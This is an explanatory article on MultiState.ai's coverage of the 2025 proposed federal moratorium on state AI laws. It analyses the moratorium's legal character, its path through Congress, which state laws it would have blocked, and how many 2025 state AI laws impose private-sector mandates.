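# Bill Kramer on federal preemption and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws

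## Bill Kramer, MultiState.ai and the moratorium in Congress

Bill Kramer, an American lawyer, is vice president and counsel at MultiState, a firm that follows state governments and advises clients on dealing with them. He launched MultiState.ai, a website and newsletter that tracks and analyses what state legislatures do about artificial intelligence. By 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and many states had begun to write their own.

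In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The proposal was Section 43201 of the House budget bill, headed "Moratorium". The House passed the bill in May, senators rewrote the section in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. MultiState.ai covered the moratorium as it moved through Congress and made several forecasts.

### Kramer and his firm

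Kramer has worked at MultiState since 2011, according to *Bill Kramer*, his biography on the firm's website. He oversees its research services, advises clients and writes *Morning MultiState*, a weekly newsletter. In 2020 he organised a tracker of state and local responses to COVID-19 for clients and the public, and started a similar project on reproductive health care before turning to AI. He previously worked in the US Senate, the California State Assembly and California's Legislative Counsel's Office.

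Kramer's career has brought him close to both sides of the dispute over the moratorium, though these connections don't establish his own view. He was deputy executive director of the Council of State Chambers, the association of state chambers of commerce, and is a member of the task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents state legislators and their staff. NCSL campaigned against the moratorium. *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, a review by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, backed it.

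Clients' fees presumably pay for MultiState's tracking, though the biography mentions clients without naming any. The intended reader is clearer from MultiState.ai's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), a November review that singles out the provisions that matter most to "regulated entities and their government affairs teams", which are those that create compliance duties. A consumer group would probably start with whom a law protects and whether anyone enforces it. The firm also offers access to lawmakers, and MultiState.ai's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) said its staff would be at the meetings of NCSL and several other legislators' groups. The commercial interests in the moratorium conflict. Companies that must comply with state laws might welcome fewer of them, while a firm that sells knowledge of fifty legislatures has more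 to sell when all of them are busy. MultiState.ai's articles don't openly argue for either side.

Kramer does not appear to have published a signed article on the moratorium, or to have commented on it or the Senate vote in any press report, podcast or panel. He discussed state AI and privacy bills as a guest on the podcast episode *AI and Privacy Legislation Impacting New Jersey* in August 2024, more than eight months before the House text appeared.

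The closest thing to Kramer's own words is a sentence in *Morning MultiState*, which the firm says he writes, though the article has no byline. The October 7, 2025 issue discussed California's new AI safety law and a similar bill then awaiting the New York governor's signature (MultiState, 2025). The writer observed that making the two more alike would "help defend against accusations of a 'patchwork' of state laws requiring federal preemption". Critics use "patchwork" to mean differing state AI laws that a company must follow all at once. On this reasoning, states can answer the criticism themselves by making their laws more alike. The writer doesn't say whether Congress should step in.

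The MultiState.ai articles are even harder to attribute to a person, because MultiState lists them under the company's name, MultiState Associates. The sitemap attaches an image file named "max" to the May and November 2025 articles on the moratorium and one named "Bill" to some other issues, but this is only weak evidence that a colleague of Kramer's wrote the moratorium articles. Their forecasts are therefore best attributed to the firm.

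### Preemption, or only a prohibition

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. This can happen because a state law conflicts with a federal one, or because Congress intends to be the only regulator of a whole field. Congress can also explicitly prohibit states from doing something, which lawyers call express preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide by Frazier and Thierer (2025) for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, classed the moratorium as express preemption because its text explicitly barred states from enforcing certain laws.

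In AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, contributors argued that the moratorium was "a prohibition, not preemption" and had little historical precedent, because Congress usually replaces state rules with a federal standard and the moratorium set none. State attorneys general made the same complaint in a letter that PYMNTS quoted, writing that the bill "does not propose any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" the states' laws.

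Frazier and Thierer respond by citing three earlier federal laws that limited state power. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating the rates, routes and services of air carriers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies out of telecommunications, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 blocked "multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". They write that in the telecommunications and internet tax cases, Congress did not replace what it took away with a new regime. They add that under the moratorium, state laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still have applied to AI, so people would have kept some legal protection.

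These examples show that Congress can preempt state law without writing a replacement, so R Street has the better case on the meaning of "preemption." They are weaker as precedents for the policy. Telecommunications already had a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and the 1996 act set out when it should hold back, but AI had no such agency. The Internet Tax Freedom Act comes closest to a ban with no federal rules in place of the state ones, but it covered certain taxes, while the moratorium would have covered most state rules aimed at a whole technology.

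The quarrel over the word reflects a disagreement about how much harm the patchwork does. AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once, though it granted that obeying both may be costly. Frazier and Thierer focus on that cost. They cite two bills, one in New York and one in Illinois, each with its own reporting and audit requirements, and argue that small laboratories and startups would be the first to feel the combined burden. Both claims can be true, so a reader's position may depend on whether the burden on startups is enough to justify overriding fifty legislatures, or whether only laws that are impossible to obey together would justify it.

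MultiState.ai's first article on the subject, *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025), adopts R Street's word "preemption" throughout. Yet it notes, following AI Frontiers, that the bill would cancel state rules while leaving the federal ones "undefined".

### The House text and the Byrd Rule

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text in May 2025. It provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" the laws it covered, as quoted by Loring, Lee and Ryan (2025), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker. These were laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with some exceptions. MultiState.ai called the ban an existential threat to state lawmakers' efforts. In the same article, the writer mistakenly says the measure would bar states from "enforcing or enacting" AI laws, when the text barred only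 enforcement. Legislatures could have kept passing AI laws during the ten-year ban, but states could not have enforced them until it ended.

MultiState.ai traced the decision to put the moratorium in a budget bill to the industry's experience with data privacy. Companies had lobbied for years for a federal privacy law that would override state laws, but had never won the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. And because the moratorium came with no federal rules, Congress did not have to agree on any.

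The Byrd Rule keeps provisions extraneous to the budget out of a reconciliation bill. The House drafters therefore attached the moratorium to a $500 million appropriation for the Department of Commerce to modernise and secure its technology systems with commercial AI. MultiState.ai expected them to argue that state regulation might interfere with that spending.

Frazier and Thierer explain why this approach was vulnerable under the Byrd Rule. Two of the rule's six tests exclude provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue, and those whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. NCSL argued that the moratorium's main effect was to limit the states' authority. Proponents pointed to the $500 million, and to the extra tax revenue that a uniform national market might bring. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the presiding officer on the rule, had to judge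 whether the provision complied. After an adverse ruling, supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it, a threshold they had chosen reconciliation to avoid.

MultiState.ai correctly expected a House floor vote before the Memorial Day weekend. The committee approved the bill 29 to 24 along party lines on May 14, Loring and colleagues report, and the full House narrowly passed it on May 22. MultiState.ai declined to predict the Byrd Rule ruling, but said the Senate majority had already shown a willingness to ignore the parliamentarian. In this case, Senate Republicans instead rewrote the provision until the parliamentarian accepted it.

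The May article also predicted that state attorneys general would challenge the moratorium in court if it became law, and that judges would spend a long time working out what its short text meant. The Senate vote left those predictions untested.

### Broadband money and the "temporary pause"

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program instead of the House's appropriation. BEAD is a federal fund of about $42 billion for broadband in the states. In the committee's first version, a state had to certify that it was complying with the moratorium or lose access to the money.

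This changed the proposal's legal character. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a shift from a mandatory moratorium to a conditional one, with federal funds as the reward for a voluntary "pause". A state willing to give up the money could keep enforcing its AI laws. The Senate version is therefore a condition on a grant, so the argument over express preemption fits it poorly.

In late June Cruz revised the text again, calling the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limiting the penalty to $500 million in new broadband funds that the budget bill would provide. This money was separate from the House's Commerce Department appropriation, which was also $500 million. The parliamentarian approved the revision, but Democrats read the wording as still putting the full $42 billion at risk, and the parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify it.

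MultiState.ai's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), published that week, called the distinction "huge" because states might give up their share of $500 million to regulate AI, but a share of $42 billion was much more to ask. Split evenly among fifty states, the smaller sum is $10 million each and the larger is $840 million. Cruz's reading made the provision a modest incentive, while few governors could have afforded to refuse it if the Democrats were right. The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) gave the smaller figure in its account of the vote, but no agency or court ever had to decide which reading was correct.

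MultiState.ai judged the politics of late June fairly well. It warned that the moratorium might not survive and named five Republican senators with concerns: Rick Scott, Josh Hawley, John Cornyn, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson. The writer also thought disagreements might make President Trump's July 4 target hard to meet, but Trump signed the bill that day, according to Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*. The article is also weak on which state laws the moratorium would block. It starts from the House text and describes laws that "would be prohibited", although under the Senate's version a state could have kept them by forgoing the money.

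### The letters to Congress

States kept objecting while the senators redrafted. NCSL (2025) had told the House committee in May that "legislative flexibility is essential" in a field changing as fast as AI, and on June 24 it told the Senate it was still opposed (NCSL, 2025). The attorneys general had written by May 21, when *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) reported on their letter. According to MultiState.ai, there were 40 of them, from both parties.

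On June 3, a bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers wrote to both chambers, arguing that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states" (quoted in National Law Review, 2025). MultiState.ai noted that the signers came from all fifty states. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina who had sponsored several AI bills, told MultiState.ai's readers that he did not want to leave the protection of his children to the federal government.

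The most damaging letter was probably the one from seventeen Republican governors, who asked Congress to strip the moratorium from a bill their own party had written. They pointed to AI laws in Republican-led states, including Utah's AI act and Arkansas's laws on deepfakes and digital replicas. This was awkward for the sponsors, who had presented the moratorium as a defence against a patchwork of burdensome rules, because Republican governors were now saying that some of those rules were sensible.

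Support also crossed party lines, though to a lesser extent. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, generally favoured the moratorium because it would give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution to smart AI protections". MultiState.ai found this notable, since Polis had signed Colorado's broad AI law in 2024 and the moratorium seemed aimed at laws like it. His support is less surprising given that, according to an earlier MultiState.ai summary, he signed that law "with reservations" and promised changes before it took effect. His argument is incomplete, however, because the moratorium did not require Congress to write any national protections.

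### The failed compromise and the vote

On June 30 Cruz and Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, announced a compromise. Blackburn had worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws against child sexual abuse material and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI. The deal would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It kept the link to BEAD, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

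To qualify for the exemption, a state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that states arguably still could not enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to save, because a law that protects people from an AI product will often burden the product. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, which MultiState.ai's November review attributes to her concern for the ELVIS Act.

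The deal collapsed during the "vote-a-rama", the series of amendment votes before the Senate passes a budget bill, which lasted 27 hours this time. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, cosponsored it. Early on July 1, the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

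MultiState.ai's next issue, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), reported that "a final compromise" had failed on a 99–1 vote. The compromise did fail, but the vote was on an amendment to remove the moratorium, with 99 votes in favour.

The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Tillis opposed it, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the decision a clear rejection of federal efforts to enforce a decade-long moratorium. The Senate did reject this moratorium in this bill, but the 99 votes are not a count of senators opposed to preemption, since they include the moratorium's chief advocate. The provision had probably lost once Blackburn left, and its remaining supporters saw no use in going on record for it.

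Despite the margin, MultiState.ai wrote in the same July issue that preemption could return "if and when" Congress attempted an AI regulatory bill of its own. State lawmakers also expected further attempts, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). By September, MultiState.ai's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported the moratorium "back in play in Congress", and in November House leaders were planning to put preemption into the annual defence bill, rather than the kind of AI regulatory bill MultiState.ai had suggested in July. MultiState.ai had come closer in May, when it wrote that even a defeat would show that the industry and its allies in Congress were willing to use "bold strategies" against the patchwork of state laws.

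## Which state laws the moratorium would have blocked

### The text and its exceptions

Section 43201 changed between the House committee and the House floor, and some of the disagreement about its reach comes from people reading different versions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) applied to state and local laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The version the House passed, preserved in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" those models and systems if they had "entered into interstate commerce". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in May that the House also added an exemption for laws that carry criminal penalties.

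The definitions are broad. An AI system is any tool that runs even partly on AI, and an AI model is a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An automated decision system is a computational process, derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. A bank's credit score would fit this last definition even if it came from statistical methods not usually called AI.

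Both House versions list four exceptions:

- Laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it. MultiState.ai's example is Utah's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules.
- Laws whose main purpose and effect is to simplify procedures such as licensing, zoning or procurement in a way that makes AI easier to adopt.
- Laws that place no substantive requirement on AI, whether for design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else. A requirement is acceptable if it comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
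- Laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats comparable non-AI systems equally.

The drafters joined these items with "and", which makes the list hard to interpret. If a law had to meet all four conditions to be exempt, an ordinary consumer protection statute would not qualify, because its purpose is not to promote AI. If any one condition were enough, every law that charges no fee would be exempt, including the ones the sponsors most wanted to stop. The sensible reading is that a law must fit one of the first three exceptions and also obey the rule on fees. According to *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock's (2025) commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the drafters of the last Senate version seem to have reorganised the list to make this clearer.

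Whether the moratorium covers a law depends on whether the law regulates an AI model, an AI system or an automated decision system, whether it imposes a requirement, and whether the same requirement applies to comparable systems that do not use AI. Almost any duty counts as a requirement because the bill includes the words "or other requirement". The bill defines the three technologies but not "regulating" or "comparable functions", and Frazier and Thierer warned that both terms could lead to litigation. For instance, it is unclear whether a voluntary scheme for AI companies would count as regulation.

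### How MultiState.ai sorted the laws

In late June 2025 MultiState.ai sorted state laws into three groups.

| Rating | Kinds of state law |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly blocked | Broad laws with duties for developers and deployers, such as Colorado's; chatbot disclosure; opt-outs and human review for important decisions that rely on AI; bans on AI with a discriminatory effect in employment; digital provenance for AI-generated content; limits on AI in insurers' reviews of care; bans on AI that sets retail prices or rents; AI-specific parts of privacy laws, such as the right to opt out of profiling |
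| Likely blocked | Children's social media laws that restrict algorithmic recommendations; rules for autonomous vehicles; disclaimers on political deepfakes; limits on access to AI that makes sexual deepfakes; specific crimes of fraud using AI or deepfakes; bans on unauthorised digital replicas; facial recognition laws |
| Likely allowed | Incentives, computing clusters and training programmes that promote AI; generally applicable laws on discrimination, consumer protection, child sexual abuse material, revenge porn and privacy; rules for state agencies' own use of AI |

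The middle group matters most for any estimate of the moratorium's effect. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calculated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws. Bloomberg Government reported that total after the Senate vote. It includes deepfake bans and autonomous vehicle rules, so it depends on a fairly broad reading of the moratorium's text.

### Four laws put through the test

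Opponents of the moratorium published the most detailed readings of individual laws. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, gave examples from six categories of state law. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated whether the moratorium was likely, possibly or unlikely to block each of sixteen state laws. Haykel wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that opposed the moratorium. Tech Policy Press published Haykel's ratings the same day in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), so that article's list is not a separate legal opinion. Both Cantwell and Haykel had a reason to read the moratorium's text broadly, because showing that it threatened many popular laws would strengthen the case against it.

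**Colorado's SB 205** is the easiest case. The law covers "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially contribute to important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. As it stood in June 2025, the law would have required developers and deployers, starting in February 2026, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Cantwell explains that a company that followed the act's specific provisions would be presumed to have used reasonable care. Those provisions include impact assessments, risk management policies, disclosures and documentation.

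Colorado's SB 205 regulates AI systems by name and imposes several of the listed requirements. It does not apply to a lender that assesses applicants by hand, so it is not generally applicable. MultiState.ai, Cantwell and Haykel all expected the moratorium to block it. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law would have survived, so a rejected applicant might still have had a claim, but the state could no longer have required companies to check for potential discrimination in advance.

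**A chatbot disclosure law** fails the test almost as clearly. Utah's 2024 act requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and imposes civil liability for some violations of consumer protection law that involve AI. The duty falls on the deployer, but it controls how an AI system may operate, and no similar duty applies to other systems. A state could have protected some of the same consumers with a general ban on misleading customers about whom they are dealing with. Maine's June 2025 law against using chatbots to pass as human came close, but it was written specifically for AI chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* lists the Maine law among those at risk.

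Commentators disagree about whether the moratorium would have blocked **a state's rules for its own use of AI**. New Hampshire bars its agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Haykel thinks the moratorium would probably have spared this law, because it does not seem to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. MultiState.ai also put state-use rules in its "likely allowed" group. Cantwell, however, lists the New Hampshire law as one the moratorium would block. On her reading, states could have kept rules for AI they developed themselves, but not for commercial products they bought.

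The wording favours Cantwell on the commerce point, because "entered into interstate commerce" describes the AI system, and a product sold across the country has entered interstate commerce whoever uses it. But a state that instructs its own agencies is arguably acting as a customer, and may not be "regulating" anything. MultiState.ai's groups also overlap here. It rated facial recognition laws as likely blocked, but in the same issue it reported Hawaii's new ban on facial recognition in automated traffic enforcement, which looks like a rule about government use.

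Commentators disagreed about whether the moratorium would have blocked **the automated-decision provisions of privacy laws**, though they generally expected the rest of these laws to survive. By Cantwell's list, seventeen states let consumers opt out of profiling. In Texas, this right covers solely automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person's life, when it contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

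MultiState.ai thought the moratorium would almost certainly block state privacy laws. Haykel said only that it might block Texas's, since a court might decide that a privacy law regulates AI incidentally. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota representative who wrote his state's privacy law, told IAPP that its profiling provisions would probably be blocked even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, expected privacy laws not to be blocked, but his reasons were mostly practical: many states have such laws, and most companies can already comply.

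The states would have had a decent textual argument. A right to opt out of all automated profiling also applies to software that follows simple hand-written rules, which need not involve AI or statistical modelling, so it seems to treat comparable systems equally. A company could reply that the definition of an automated decision system leaves hardly any comparable systems outside it. "Almost certainly" is therefore too confident for these clauses.

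The same definition conflicts with advice that Frazier and Thierer gave to the states. They suggested that a state worried about AI in lending could avoid the moratorium by strengthening its anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems. But automated decision systems are one of the three things the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, video or recording, usually made with AI. In May, MultiState.ai suggested that many laws against deepfakes might be safe from the moratorium because the bill covered laws regulating AI models but was "silent" on the content that models produce. Many state laws punish the person who spreads a deepfake and place no requirements on the model's developer. South Carolina, for example, had just passed a law making it unlawful to intentionally share a forged intimate image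 of someone without their consent. MultiState.ai made an exception for proposals such as a New York bill that would require generative models to attach provenance data to their output.

In June, MultiState.ai listed several kinds of deepfake law as likely blocked but did not explain the change. The new words "limiting, restricting" might be the reason, since a law can limit the use of an AI system without setting a standard for the system itself.

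Each reading is right about some of these laws. The June reading is correct about laws that restrict access to AI tools for making sexual deepfakes, because those laws regulate the tools. The May reading better fits disclaimer rules for political ads, which place a duty on the campaign that publishes the ad. The third exception protects laws that place no requirement on AI models or systems, and a campaign's duty is not obviously a requirement on either. Haykel also saw that a court might distinguish an AI system from its output, and so said only that the moratorium might block Wisconsin's disclaimer law. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block similar laws with civil penalties in Washington, Montana and Arizona, but did not discuss this distinction.

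The best argument for the June reading comes from employment law. Most commentators agreed that limiting how employers use AI counts as regulating AI. If so, a ban on using AI to imitate a candidate might count as well. The moratorium would have been less likely to block a state law against publishing any deceptive fake, however it was made.

Whether the moratorium would have blocked criminal deepfake laws depended on the version of the bill. The House text exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. MultiState.ai's June article quotes the House text's operative words but lists only the four original exceptions, so it wrongly counts deepfake fraud crimes among the laws that the House version would probably block. The Senate committee's text of June 5, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces,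 has no criminal exemption. MultiState.ai's rating may therefore be right for the Senate bill, though not for the reason it gave.

Even the House exemption would have protected only part of some laws. Virginia makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation, and also lets the people depicted sue for damages. Haykel concluded that the House text would have saved the criminal part and put the civil part at risk. Cantwell made the same distinction for sexual deepfakes, although she acknowledged that Washington's law might survive as content-neutral. Read literally, the exemption also meant that states could have tried to save a chatbot disclosure rule by making violations a crime.

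### The ELVIS Act and the five-year compromise

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's right of publicity, which gives people control over the use of their identity, to cover a person's real or simulated voice. Before the compromise, Cruz dismissed Blackburn's concern about the act, saying his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she would probably side with Cruz if he was correct.

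Cruz's confidence is hard to justify from the wording. Haykel thought the outcome for Tennessee's law would depend on how much of it a court examined. The 2024 act alone targets AI, but the state could argue that it only closes a loophole in an older intellectual property statute that doesn't target AI. Illinois could have made a similar argument for its ban on discriminatory AI in employment, which it added to its general Human Rights Act. Haykel still rated the Illinois law as likely to be blocked and Tennessee's as only possibly blocked.

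The Cruz-Blackburn compromise would have protected generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, and "a body of common law". To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving its broader purpose.

Arnold and Bullock argued that this condition probably applied to everything on the list. They relied partly on a comma that separates the condition from the earlier items, and partly on common sense. Common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so the condition would have little effect if it applied only to common law. The ELVIS Act, by contrast, almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. On this reading, the compromise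 would not have protected Tennessee's law, even though its text named that law as an example. Arnold and Bullock added that the condition might also expose facial recognition and data protection laws that earlier drafts would have exempted as generally applicable.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected this interpretation. It argued that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption, and that the greater risk was that states would stretch "generally applicable" to cover laws aimed at AI. That risk is real, but the article does not explain what "undue or disproportionate burden" would mean if the phrase did not affect the named laws. Arnold and Bullock's interpretation is more convincing, though they accept that other readings are possible.

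Some objections to the compromise were overstated. Cantwell warned in a Senate Commerce Committee statement that it would override decades-old state laws on robocalls, because automatic dialling machines fall within the definition of AI. But a machine that only dials numbers and plays a recording does not obviously use AI, or produce a score or recommendation that influences anyone's decision. Her warning about children's online safety laws that regulate recommendation algorithms was more plausible, since those algorithms seem to fit the definitions.

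### Who would have decided

Companies could probably have taken these disputes to court without waiting for the Department of Commerce to act, by asking a judge to stop a state from enforcing its AI law. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a companion commentary on enforcement, pointed out that the Senate text contained a plain prohibition and did not make the loss of broadband money the only remedy. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act.

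Frazier and Thierer thought judges might interpret unclear terms narrowly, because courts often presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to. A narrow reading would have helped states defend disclaimer rules and profiling opt-outs. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the presumption applies when Congress expressly preempts state law. MultiState.ai wrote in June that many questions remained about which state and local laws the moratorium would block, and that the courts would probably have to answer them.

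## How many state AI laws regulate companies

On November 21, 2025, as Republicans in Congress renewed their push for preemption, MultiState.ai released *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which lists 136 AI laws that states had enacted that year. Only 26 of them place a mandate on private developers or deployers.

### AI-related laws and private-sector mandates

"AI-related" is a broad category. MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients who follow AI for different reasons, and its public total combines dozens of subtopics. Study committees, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, regulatory sandboxes and budget items for AI education are all included, so a law that funds AI lessons counts the same as one that regulates chatbots.

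A private-sector mandate is a specific compliance duty for an organisation that builds an AI system (a developer) or uses one in its business (a deployer). MultiState.ai checked each of the 136 laws for such a duty, then sorted the mandates by who must comply and whether they apply broadly or only to one industry or use. It updated the totals at the end of the year in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

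| Kind of law enacted in 2025 | November count | Year-end count |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Public-sector use of AI only | 19 | 22 |
| No mandate at all | 26 | 27 |
| Private-sector mandate | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

The November figures were not final, because seven states were still in session and New York's governor had not yet decided on the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. New York often uses two companion bills to make one law, and MultiState.ai counted each pair once among the laws but twice among the bills introduced. Two of the Virginia laws were from 2024, because that state's session covered both years.

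MultiState.ai's newsletter announcing the report has two errors. It gives the share of laws without a private-sector mandate (110 of 136) as 69%, but the report correctly gives 81%. It also refers to 26 laws with "broad private-sector mandates", although the report classes only five as broad. The report itself incorrectly gives 136 of 1,136 bills as 10%, when the figure is 12%.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. Texas's SB 441 requires websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request, yet MultiState.ai leaves it out of the 26. Utah's SB 332 appears both as an example of a law without a mandate and as one of the 26. New Mexico's HB 178 is also among the 26, but it only directs the state's nursing board to write standards for AI. Reclassifying a few laws like these would still leave mandates at roughly a fifth of the total.

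### What the 26 laws require

Four of the 26 are **broad mandates on developers**, three from California and one from Texas. The best known is California's SB 53, which covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Its main duties fall on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. MultiState.ai's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* instead gives a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which seems to be a mix-up with New York's RAISE Act.

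Under SB 53, a large developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework that explains how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law protects employees who report serious safety risks. Unlike SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, it does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down completely.

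The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, or HB 149) is in the same group but requires much less of companies. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed a far more demanding bill, and legislators then limited many of its duties to the public sector. Most of the remaining rules for companies are prohibitions on using AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact on such a class is not enough to show intent to discriminate.

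Under TRAIGA, Texas's attorney general can demand documents about a company's AI systems, including their data sources. A company has a defence if it corrects a violation and follows a recognised risk management framework. MultiState.ai says the law also kept some broad transparency mandates for private deployers, but MultiState.ai's own summary of the law lists none. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the disclosure duty as applying to state agencies.

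The six **narrow mandates on developers** cover companion chatbots and chatbots that pose as health professionals. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law exempts customer service and video game bots.

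Only one law, Utah's SB 332, is a **broad mandate on deployers**. It extends the state's 2024 disclosure act to July 2027, so states created no new broad duty for deployers in 2025. The Utah act requires some licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI unprompted, while telemarketers and others must disclose it only if asked. Legislators introduced about a dozen such broad bills in 2025. A Virginia bill came closest to becoming law, but the governor vetoed it.

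The remaining 15 laws are **narrow mandates on deployers**: five in health care, three on chatbots, two each on sexual deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and one each on schools, public utilities and food delivery. Nebraska's LB 77 is typical. When health insurers' reviewers decide whether treatment is medically necessary, the law prevents them from denying, delaying or changing care solely because of an AI algorithm.

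### Other counts

Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum tracked a narrower set of 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private-sector AI. They left out criminal law updates, task forces, and areas such as elections and housing. They counted 20 bills as enacted because legislatures had passed them, but nine of those were still awaiting a governor's decision. Newsom later vetoed some of the nine, including SB 7, a bill on AI in employment decisions.

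Only twelve laws appear on both the Forum's list and MultiState.ai's. Some differences have an obvious cause. For example, the Forum excludes housing, so its list omits New York's law on rent-setting algorithms. Other differences suggest that MultiState.ai's count of 26 is too low. The Forum includes a Montana law that requires risk management policies for critical infrastructure facilities, and Connecticut's changes to its privacy law, which add duties for companies that use automated decisions. MultiState.ai counts neither, though both look like private-sector mandates.

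Other trackers differ even more. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) reports that a Vanderbilt University database had 219 AI laws for 2025 by August, while IAPP's tracker had six by July. The IAPP tracker covers only bills that apply to the private sector generally, so it leaves out most single-industry rules. Because the number of state AI laws depends so heavily on the definition used, a total means little without that definition.

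### The patchwork argument and the count

Critics of state regulation usually count bills. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, warned that lawmakers, mostly in the states, had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months. They acknowledged that many would fail, and they approved of some, such as those that set up studies. But they feared that if several states passed laws like the RAISE Act, AI laboratories would need different auditors with different standards in different states. They also thought vague terms such as "reasonable care" would create uncertainty.

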